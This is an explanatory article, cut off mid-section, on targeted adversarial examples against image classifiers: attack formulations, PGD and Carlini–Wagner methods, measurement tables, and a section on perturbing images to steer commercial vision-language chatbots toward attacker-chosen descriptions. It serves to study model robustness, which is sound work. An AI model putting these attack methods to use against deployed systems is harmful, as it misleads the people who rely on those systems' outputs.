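# Targeted adversarial examples: why a small input change can move a classifier from any class to any other

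## What a targeted attack is and why it looks hard

A targeted adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a trained classifier gives it a label the attacker chose in advance. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A well-known example is a photograph of a tabby cat in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), an announcement by the research group labsix. The photograph was altered so that Google's InceptionV3 network labels it guacamole. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, by Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), shows an original and an altered picture of this kind side by side. They look the same, but the network labels the first "tabby cat" with 88% confidence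 and the second "guacamole" with 99%.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye picks guacamole arbitrarily from the thousand available classes. OpenAI altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the same network labeled it "desktop computer". The effect was fragile, since enlarging the altered picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Still, the attacker seems free to choose which wrong label the network gives, and this is much harder to explain than the network making an error.

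### Classifiers and decision regions

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. InceptionV3 takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so an image x is a list of n = 268,203 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One can also think of x as a single point in a space of n dimensions. For each of its m classes the network computes a raw score, the logit Z_i(x), and the label is the class with the highest logit:

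C(x) = argmax_i Z_i(x)

Finally, the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j). A figure like "99% guacamole" is one of these numbers. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

The classifier labels every point of the input space this way, including the vast majority, which look like static. The set of all points with the same label is the decision region of that class, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. The regions fill the space without overlapping. A region may have holes or consist of many separate pieces.

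An attack starts from a point x in the region of one class, the source class, and adds a perturbation δ so that x + δ lies in the region of another class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses this target class, t, in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success.

### How to measure the change

"Slightly" needs a number, and the literature uses several. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, work with the three most common:

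- L0 counts how many input values change at all. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.)
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker shifts every value of a 299 × 299 colour image by 2/255, two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. L0 is then 268,203, L-infinity is about 0.008 and L2 is about 4.1. Turning one black pixel white instead gives an L0 of 3, an L-infinity of 1 and an L2 of about 1.7. The white pixel is the smaller change by L2, the Euclidean distance, even though a careful viewer could find it. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

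Another drawback of L2 is that it grows with the size of the image even when the change per pixel stays the same. To compare images of different resolutions, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 length divided by n. For the uniform shift of 2/255, the MSE is about 0.00006 at any resolution.

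### The problem as a formula

With a measure of size in hand, Carlini and Wagner write the targeted problem as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition only ensures that the result is a valid image. For an untargeted attack, the first condition becomes C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), assuming the network labelled the original correctly.

The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so naming a target can never make the optimal perturbation smaller. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest adversarial example. How much larger the perturbation gets when a target is named depends on how the target is chosen, so they report an average case (a random wrong class), a best case (the easiest wrong class) and a worst case (the hardest).

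The target must also beat every other class, which is easy to overlook when one thinks of an attack as a passage from cat to guacamole. Take a network with three classes and these invented logits:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Guacamole | Label | Strongest rival minus guacamole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | cat | 4.0 |
| First change | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 | dog | 3.6 |
| Second change | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | dog | 1.0 |
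| Third change | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | guacamole | −0.5 |

The first change is small and is enough for an untargeted attack. The second raises guacamole well above cat, but the targeted attack still fails because dog now has the highest score. The third succeeds, but the attacker had to lower the score for dog as well. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV3, has a thousand classes, so the target must score higher than 999 others at once, while an untargeted attack only needs any other class to score higher than the source.

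The last column of the table is the quantity on which Carlini and Wagner build their attack:

f(x + δ) = max_{i≠t} Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ)

This difference between logits is negative exactly when the classifier picks the target class. A search needs a quantity like this because the label stays constant until it flips, which leaves no slope to follow, while the difference changes smoothly almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such substitutes for the label and found a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst.

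### Projected gradient descent

The most common search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It turns the problem around slightly. The attacker fixes a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one value, and looks for an image within that budget to which the network gives the target label. The targeted version uses the loss L(x, t) = −log p_t(x), which is large when the network thinks the target unlikely and falls towards zero as its probability approaches 1. It runs like this:

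1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the target class.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image. This takes one backward pass and yields one number per input value: the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
4. Move every value a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
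5. Project. Wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection and sgn for the sign of each entry:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − α · sgn ∇ₓL(x_k, t) )

PGD uses the same method as training, but it adjusts one image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit the images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the usual untargeted form, which has a plus sign instead of a minus sign and the correct label in place of t. This form increases the loss on the correct label without specifying which class the image should end up in.

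The loss also accounts for the rival classes. Expanding the softmax gives L = log(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(Z_i − Z_t)), so every class still ahead of the target adds a large term, and the strongest rival adds the largest. In the invented example, dog dominates the sum after the second change, so the next steps would mainly lower dog's score relative to the target's.

Athalye's cat example shows how quickly a targeted attack can succeed. The attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 2/255, following the gradient itself instead of only its sign. At step 10 the loss was 4.19, which corresponds to a guacamole probability of about 1.5%. It fell to 0.58 (about 56%) by step 20, 0.032 (about 97%) by step 30, and 0.0089 (just over 99%) by step 100.

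The loss of a deep network is a rugged function of the image, so such a search could get stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many different places but with very similar losses and no outliers. Those runs were untargeted, so they are only indirect evidence about targeted search. A successful attack of either kind proves that a perturbation of its size suffices, but a smaller one may exist.

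Step 3 assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights and can compute gradients through it. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) treat this perfect-knowledge setting as a way to evaluate the worst case. It is also the natural setting for studying where the decision boundaries lie, because the results don't depend on gaps in the attacker's knowledge.

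### Which early attacks chose their target

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004 work on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen word changes got a message past a linear classifier. In 2013, two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks, with different aims.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how well malware detectors withstand an attacker. Their algorithm is recognisably PGD. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score and projects the input back whenever it strays too far from the original. But their classifiers had only two classes, legitimate and malicious, so targeted and untargeted attacks were the same, as there was only one wrong label to reach. In a demonstration on digits, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier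 labelled it a "7", though the altered image bore only a weak resemblance to a 7.

While studying what deep networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that an imperceptible change to a correctly classified image can change the label a network assigns. Like most people in computer vision, they had expected the label to stay the same, because such a change does not turn one object into another. Their 2013 paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was the first on this problem in deep networks, and it defined the attack as targeted: given an image x and a label l, find the smallest change r for which the network assigns l to x + r. They searched for r with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. In their best-known figure, the network AlexNet classifies altered versions of quite different, randomly picked photographs all as "ostrich". Their statistics on MNIST, however, counted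 any misclassification as a success, so most of their measurements were of untargeted attacks.

Later methods were also either targeted or untargeted. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, originally only pushed the image away from its correct class. So did the iterated version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Kurakin and colleagues found the results uninteresting on ImageNet, where the network might only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted variant that aims at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane. Of the other attacks that Carlini and Wagner review, the saliency-map attack JSMA was targeted, changing a few pixels at a time to raise the score of a chosen class, while DeepFool was untargeted and moved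 the image toward the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner's own three attacks, one for each norm, were all targeted.

### Why it ought to be difficult

People usually picture decision regions as a map. Biggio and Roli draw one with blue, red and green dots on a plane and black lines for the boundaries. The attack starts from a blue dot. An untargeted attack moves the dot across the nearest boundary, into the red region. A targeted attack has to move it to the green region, which is further away. A grey circle marks how far the attacker may move the dot.

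On a flat map, adding more classes would make a targeted attack harder. Euler's formula for planar graphs puts the average number of neighbors per region below six, however many regions there are, provided that each region is in one piece. With a thousand classes, a typical region would border about five others, and a given point inside it would be close to one or two of those borders. Reaching any other class would mean crossing the regions in between. A small change might turn a cat into a lynx, but guacamole should be at the far end of the map, and getting there should take a change that anyone could see.

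The size of the regions also makes targeted attacks look harder. A classifier divides the input space into one region per class, so with m classes the average region holds 1/m of the space. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular region, which may be very small, while an untargeted attacker can land anywhere outside the source region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that targeted attacks are commonly considered harder and that most theory covers only untargeted ones.

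The cat photograph does not behave like a dot on this map. Shamir and colleagues (2019) concluded that if a small change can move any point of any class to any other class, then every point seems to lie close to the boundary with every class at once, as though the regions were intertwined like a fractal. They called this counterintuitive and mysterious, and proposed a mathematical account in which the size of the change needed depends on the number of classes. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) called the usual two-dimensional drawing highly misleading and asked how there can be an image of guacamole next to any cat.

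Explanations of untargeted errors do not easily extend to targeted attacks. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, yet densely spread, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near almost every test image. To explain targeted attacks, this guess would need a separate dense set for each target class, all passing close to the same image. Other arguments start from the fact that in a high-dimensional space, most points of a large blob lie near its surface. Shamir and colleagues objected in 2019 that this puts a point next to some other blob, but probably only one, and leaves the remaining classes as far away as before.

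A point can be close to every region at once. Even on a plane, the center of a pie chart touches all the slices. Such points are rare on a plane, however, and a dot placed at random will almost always miss them. Targeted attacks are strange because ordinary photographs, which nobody chose for their position, seem to sit at such points.

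## How small a change is enough: the measurements

Since 2015, researchers have measured how close images lie to each of a classifier's decision regions, first using handwritten digits and later photographs of different sizes. Any explanation of targeted attacks has to account for these measurements.

### Every digit to every other digit

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried every combination of source and target class on MNIST. They attacked LeNet, an early network for reading digits, with the saliency-map attack JSMA, introduced in the same paper. At each step, JSMA uses gradients to estimate, for every pair of pixels, how much the target's score would rise and the sum of the other scores would fall if both pixels were brightened. It turns the best pair fully white and repeats until the network outputs the target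 label or 14.5% of the pixels, about 112 of 784, have changed.

Papernot and colleagues reached all 90 combinations of source and target digit, using one image of each digit and no limit on the number of pixels changed. They then ran the attack on 30,000 images with nine targets each, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts produced the chosen label. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels.

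Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard for the attack to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably largely because the attack could only turn pixels white. MNIST digits are white on black, so it could add strokes but never erase them. A 1 or a 7 has few strokes, so it is easy to change by adding more and hard to produce that way. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that could only darken pixels, which succeeded in just 64.7% of attempts.

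Papernot and colleagues give another reason, based on following the class probabilities during the attacks. They found that some pairs were harder because more pixels had to change before the image left the source class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some source classes. On this account, most of the effort goes into causing any error at all, and the choice of target adds a fairly constant amount. This can't fully explain even the MNIST results, though, since 1 was the hardest target overall.

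These changes were small in the sense that the digits stayed legible, although the white specks are easy to see. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 71% when it had changed more.

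### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A year later, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average to reach a random target on their own MNIST network. Two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56 on the same network.

All three of their attacks build on the one for L2. It puts the size of the change and the logit difference f (the strongest rival's score minus the target's) into a single quantity:

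minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( f(x + δ), 0 )

The second term disappears once the target has the highest score, leaving only the size of the change to minimise. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the target, but if it is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They then round every value to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store, and adjust the result if rounding has made the attack fail.

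The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value and keeps it fixed. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. The L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes fit under it.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack reached its target. The table gives the mean size of the change. L0 is the number of pixels changed, and L2 and L∞ are measured on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

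| Images | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
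| ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

(With a thousand ImageNet classes to choose from, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases with 100 random targets. Their own table labels these columns "untargeted" and "least likely".)

The L2 figures are easier to judge as a typical change per value. Dividing by the square root of the number of values and multiplying by 255 gives the root mean square change in brightness levels. For a random target, this is about 16 levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure means that most values don't change at all. Changing slightly more than a fifth of them by one level would produce it. Even the hardest ImageNet targets require a root mean square change of only about one level.

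Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level. Elsewhere they call this an extreme example, and their table fits that more cautious wording. One level is 0.004, which was the mean change for the easiest target, while a random target needed 0.006 on average and the hardest needed 0.01, or about two and a half levels. Even that change would be invisible. On MNIST, most of the L2 changes were also invisible, but turning a 7 into a 6 left visible traces in every norm.

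How much the choice of target affects the size of the change needed depends a good deal on the norm. On ImageNet, a random target required 1.5 times as much change as the easiest target in L-infinity, 3 times as much in L2 and 8.5 times as much in L0. The choice of target therefore matters most when an attacker wants to change as few pixels as possible, and much less when every pixel may change.

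All these numbers are upper bounds on the smallest change that would work, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for attacks of this kind. A weak search can make a network look safe. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on a single ImageNet network with random target classes, the single-step fast gradient sign method succeeded 2% of the time, while its iterated version succeeded 99% of the time.

Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on distilled networks every time. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 change for a random target was 0.60, up from 0.33 on undistilled networks but still tiny. The earlier attacks had failed because distillation made the gradients they relied on so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

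A better search can also change what the result looks like. When Papernot and colleagues started JSMA from an all-black image, it produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks and obtained every label, but none of the resulting images contained a recognisable digit.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Carlini and Wagner found that reaching a random target class took a larger L2 change than reaching the easiest one: 1.3 times as large on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. Image size may not explain the increase, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as the other two, which gives the attacker more chances to find an easy target. Carlini and Wagner also used a different network for each dataset, and they warn that results are not directly comparable between models.

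Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of image size by using the same pictures at several resolutions. They took three collections of large images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images from ten image generators, and the network has to tell which generator made each one.

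They scaled every image down to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, which varied the number of input values from 12,288 to 480,000 while keeping the content the same. For each collection and resolution, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: normally, with adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels), and with each of two defences that clean up the input first, JPEG compression and denoising. This gave 64 networks per collection and 192 in total.

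The researchers ran PGD with a budget too large to limit the attack, stopped as soon as the label changed, and recorded the MSE at that point. Their summary figure is the MSE at which 90% of the attacks have succeeded. For targeted attacks, they tried every class as the target and left out images that already belonged to that class or had its label. The table shows both the average over all targets and the figure for the hardest target. All MSE figures are in units of 0.00001, and the last column converts the average targeted figure into brightness levels.

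| Collection | Resolution | Untargeted MSE | Targeted MSE, average | Ratio | Targeted MSE, hardest | Ratio | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 66.7 | 255 | 3.82 | 417 | 6.25 | 12.9 |
| VegSeed | 128 | 10.0 | 33.2 | 3.32 | 45.0 | 4.50 | 4.6 |
| VegSeed | 256 | 7.36 | 16.0 | 2.17 | 21.9 | 2.97 | 3.2 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 4.32 | 9.71 | 2.25 | 13.6 | 3.15 | 2.5 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 31.5 | 112 | 3.56 | 172 | 5.46 | 8.5 |
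| Food-30 | 128 | 14.9 | 47.2 | 3.17 | 74.6 | 5.00 | 5.5 |
| Food-30 | 256 | 8.65 | 25.3 | 2.92 | 35.9 | 4.15 | 4.1 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 5.66 | 14.9 | 2.63 | 25.0 | 4.41 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 7.11 | 24.6 | 3.46 | 45.9 | 6.46 | 4.0 |
| ResynthDB | 128 | 3.75 | 8.51 | 2.27 | 12.8 | 3.41 | 2.4 |
| ResynthDB | 256 | 0.648 | 1.63 | 2.52 | 2.41 | 3.71 | 1.0 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | 0.328 | 1.28 | 3.90 | 2.13 | 6.48 | 0.9 |

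In the first row, the average targeted MSE is 0.00255. Its square root is 0.0505, and 0.0505 × 255 is about 13 levels. At 400 × 400, the MSE is 0.0000971, which gives about 2.5 levels. A root mean square change of 13 levels can show up as grain on a plain background, while 2.5 levels is very hard to notice. These figures are for the network that best resisted untargeted attacks at each resolution, which was nearly always adversarially trained. Smaller untargeted changes fooled the other networks in the comparison.

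Because MSE is a squared quantity, an MSE ratio of 3.82 corresponds to a distance ratio of 1.95, and an MSE ratio of 2.25 corresponds to a distance ratio of 1.5. A targeted attack therefore had to move the small seed pictures about twice as far as an untargeted attack did, and the large ones 1.5 times as far. Each ratio compares thresholds for 90% of a group of attacks, so it describes the group and may differ for a single image.

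The table uses the most robust network at each resolution, which is not always the same one. On VegSeed, an EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 × 64 and a ResNet-50 at the three higher resolutions, so part of the steep drop between the first two rows comes from the change of network. The untargeted figure in the table falls by a factor of 15 from the lowest resolution to the highest, but for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone it falls by a factor of 5.6. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison across resolutions because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at all four. There the average ratio falls steadily from 3.56 to 2.63, or from 1.9 to 1.6 in distance.

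ResynthDB does not follow this pattern. Its ratio falls from 3.46 to 2.27, then climbs to 2.52 and 3.90. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute such exceptions to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations at high resolution are extremely small. That may be right, but two other causes are possible. First, the most robust network changes twice in this series, ending with one built on CLIP (OpenAI's model trained on images and their captions), which rescales every picture to 224 × 224. Second, the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for the targeted ones. A step that is too coarse overshoots the boundary, which would inflate the targeted figure most where distances are smallest. The ratio for the hardest target also rises from 256 × 256 to 400 × 400 in all three collections. The claim that the gap narrows with resolution is therefore well supported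 up to 256 × 256 for VegSeed and Food-30, but less certain beyond that.

In every row, the targeted MSE falls as the resolution rises, for both the average target and the hardest one. Whether this means that the target region gets closer depends on the measure. The L2 length of the average targeted change grows slightly on VegSeed, from about 5.6 at 64 × 64 to 6.8 at 400 × 400, and more than doubles on Food-30, from 3.7 to 8.5. But at a constant MSE the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25, so the attacks on large images change each pixel much less on average. MSE is the better guide to what a viewer might notice, while L2 length matters more for arguments about geometry.

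Some target classes also required larger changes than others within a single network. On VegSeed at 64 × 64, the hardest class needed an MSE of 0.00417 against an average of 0.00255, about 1.3 times the distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked every pair of source and target classes and found none that was practically unreachable.

### One change for many pictures

All of these attacks fit a perturbation to one image and one target. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single perturbation P that could be added to many different images and give each one its own separately chosen label. For example, the same small perturbation would make a classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur.

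Fort adds the same P to all the images, computes the usual loss for each image and its target, averages the losses and follows the gradient with respect to P. With a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, 200 steps were enough to move every image to its target class in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some did not, probably because the search concentrated on the easier ones. The number of images that a single P could move also grew with resolution, roughly in line with its logarithm.

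From these results Fort estimates how many places around an image hold a confident prediction of some class. Suppose there are N such places, and a given perturbation lands each image in one of them at random. With C classes, the chance that one image lands in its target class is 1/C, and the chance that n images all do so is (1/C)ⁿ. For one of the N places to work for all n images, N has to be at least about Cⁿ. So

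N ≈ Cⁿ

where n is the largest number of images the attacker can handle at once. With C = 1,000 and n = 160 this gives 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort describes the result more loosely, as 10 to a power of the order of 100, and concludes that no defence can work by listing the dangerous points and training on them.

The experiment is more convincing than the count. Fort calls the argument for the count a toy model, and it assumes that each image is surrounded by many small cells, which a perturbation hits by chance. The attack would also succeed if each image had just one large region per class nearby, only a thousand in total, and the directions to these regions differed from image to image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which is enough for one perturbation to contain a separate component for each of 160 images.

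More recent evidence is also against separate cells. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tested whether a loop of images with the same label can be filled in with more images of that label. Every sampled loop could be filled, across several pretrained classifiers, within the resolution of the test. The decision region of a class thus seems to be one connected piece without holes. The paper also notes that such a region can still have a boundary close to natural images. Fort's "regions" may be many places where a few very large regions come near the image.

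Multi-attacks are also not very small. Fort reports that the largest change to a single value was well above the customary limit of 8 levels out of 255, though it shrank as resolution increased. Multi-attacks show how much control an attacker has, but are weaker evidence of how close the class regions are. Fort found one perturbation that, when added repeatedly to a picture of a container ship, gives a different chosen label each time, ten labels in a row. Fort also found two perturbations for which, on the plane they span in input space, the points labelled "turtle" form the outline of a tortoise against a background of "daisy". Images of pure noise were as easy to attack together as real photographs. Averaging the outputs of several networks made multi-attacks harder.

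In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest point of the decision boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. On a normally trained network, the changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction. The boundary was also close in most random directions between these 50, at least among those where the search met it before leaving the range of valid images. Although the attacks were untargeted, they led to several different wrong classes around the same image. A photograph therefore lies near the boundary in a great many directions at once, but a targeted attack is still needed to establish that each of the other classes lies in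 one of them.

### Current vision models

Most of the networks so far are convolutional, which means they scan the image with small filters. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, have been no harder to steer in tests so far. *RLGPA* (2026) attacks a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet by changing as few pixels as possible, and the attacker sees only the label the network returns. The median untargeted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the median targeted attack changed 0.34%. At the largest number of queries, their success rates were 99.5% and 88.5%. The targeted attack needed eight or nine times as many pixels as the untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner's L0 figures from 2016 give nearly the same ratio, although they attacked a different network and had full access to it.

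An attacker can also control more than the top label. *QuadAttack* (2023) makes the network's top labels match an ordered list drawn at random beforehand. It works on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. When the list is very different from the network's original ranking, the chosen labels often end up in the right order but with hardly any margin between their scores.

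*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) uses a target image instead of a target label. The attack alters a medical image to make its embedding, the network's internal summary of the image, align with that of another image. About 76% of attempts counted as a match.

Commercial chatbots that accept images have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a scene for the model to describe. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, did this with GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They computed the perturbations on open models and reached success rates of up to 97%, or up to 93% without querying the commercial model beforehand. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error below 0.001, or a root mean square change below about 8 levels. This limit is higher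 than the 2.5 levels for the large VegSeed images, but the attackers had no access to the target model's weights.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested similar attacks with a limit of 16 levels per value. Participants judged about 32% of the images altered by its new method to be perturbed, and about 30% of those altered by an older method. Most of the altered images therefore passed as normal, but not all. In some cases GPT-o3, one of the reasoning models tested, zoomed in on the suspicious part of a picture and described it as uncertain, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

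Other results are less favourable to the attacker. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes targeted perturbations on CLIP and applies them to other networks. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, 95.3% of the attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded, but only 14.6% of those aimed at "road" did. Four other networks showed the same gap. The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by colours or other coarse features, which a small perturbation can hardly imitate. When the attacker has the network's weights, as Carlini and Wagner did, harder targets require a larger change, but the attack hardly ever fails.

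The clearest exception comes from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which tested attacks on several small models that answer questions about images. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B with the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, whatever the budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be harder to steer, or this search method may suit it badly, as happened with distilled networks, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time until Carlini and Wagner used a better method.

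## First view: the cost depends on the number of classes

Shamir and colleagues (2019) argue that if a network distinguishes m classes, changing about m input values should be enough to make it assign any label to any image, however deep the network is and however many values the image has. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that would be about 1,000 of 150,528 values, or less than 1%.

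The claim concerns L0, the number of changed values, and leaves open how far each value moves. The argument starts with a simplified classifier whose boundaries are all flat, where one can count the possibilities, and then turns to real networks. (In the simplified classifier, m stands for the number of boundaries. In the networks, it stands for the number of classes.)

### Cells between hyperplanes

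A hyperplane is the set of inputs at which a linear expression a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b equals zero. It is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three, and it divides the space into a positive and a negative side. Several hyperplanes cut the space into cells, each identified by a list of plus and minus signs, one per hyperplane. Twenty hyperplanes can therefore produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells if the space has at least twenty dimensions. Shamir and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns a label to each cell. Many cells can have the same label, so the region of a class may have any shape.

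An attacker sometimes has to change every input to move from one cell to another, as when every input is below 1 in the first cell and above 2 in the second. But bounding two such cells takes 2n hyperplanes, where n is the number of inputs, and for a photograph that means hundreds of thousands. With a few dozen hyperplanes in unrelated directions, the attacker usually has to change far fewer inputs.

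The coefficients form a matrix M with one row for each hyperplane and one column for each input. An input's column lists how much each of the m expressions rises when that input rises by 1. Let S be the sign list of the target cell. By Theorem 1 of the paper, if some combination of at most k columns has exactly the signs S, an attacker can get from any point of any cell to the target cell by changing at most k inputs.

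To prove this, we use a vector d that corresponds to the combination. It has at most k nonzero entries, and Md has the signs S. Let y = x + c·d for some positive number c. The m expressions then change from Mx + b to Mx + b + c·Md. As c increases, Mx + b stays fixed, while c·Md grows in proportion to c and has the right sign in every row. Once c is large enough, c·Md outweighs the fixed part in all m rows, so y has the sign list S and lies in the target cell. It differs from x in at most k inputs.

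Here is an invented case with three hyperplanes. At the starting point the expressions equal 5, −4 and 1, so the cell is (+, −, +), and the target cell is (−, +, +). Raising the first input by 1 changes the expressions by −3, −1 and 2, and raising the second changes them by 1, 2 and 1. Neither column has the target's signs, but their sum, (−2, 1, 3), does. If the attacker raises both inputs by c, the expressions become 5 − 2c, −4 + c and 1 + 3c, and all the signs are right as soon as c exceeds 4. (For c between 2.5 and 4 the point lies in a third cell, but only the end point matters.)

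The theorem leaves out limits on the input values. If the two inputs in the example are pixel values between 0 and 1, neither can rise by 4. Shamir and colleagues let every value range from minus to plus infinity, and note that their analysis therefore does not apply directly to images.

### A million inputs or 250

Whether a suitable combination exists depends on how many columns there are to choose from. Shamir and colleagues assume the columns are random, with each entry equally likely to be positive or negative, and work out the case of twenty hyperplanes.

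If only one input may change, a single column has to get all twenty signs right. There are about a million possible sign lists, so the classifier needs about a million inputs before one of the columns is likely to match. (An attacker can lower an input as well as raise it, which roughly halves this figure.)

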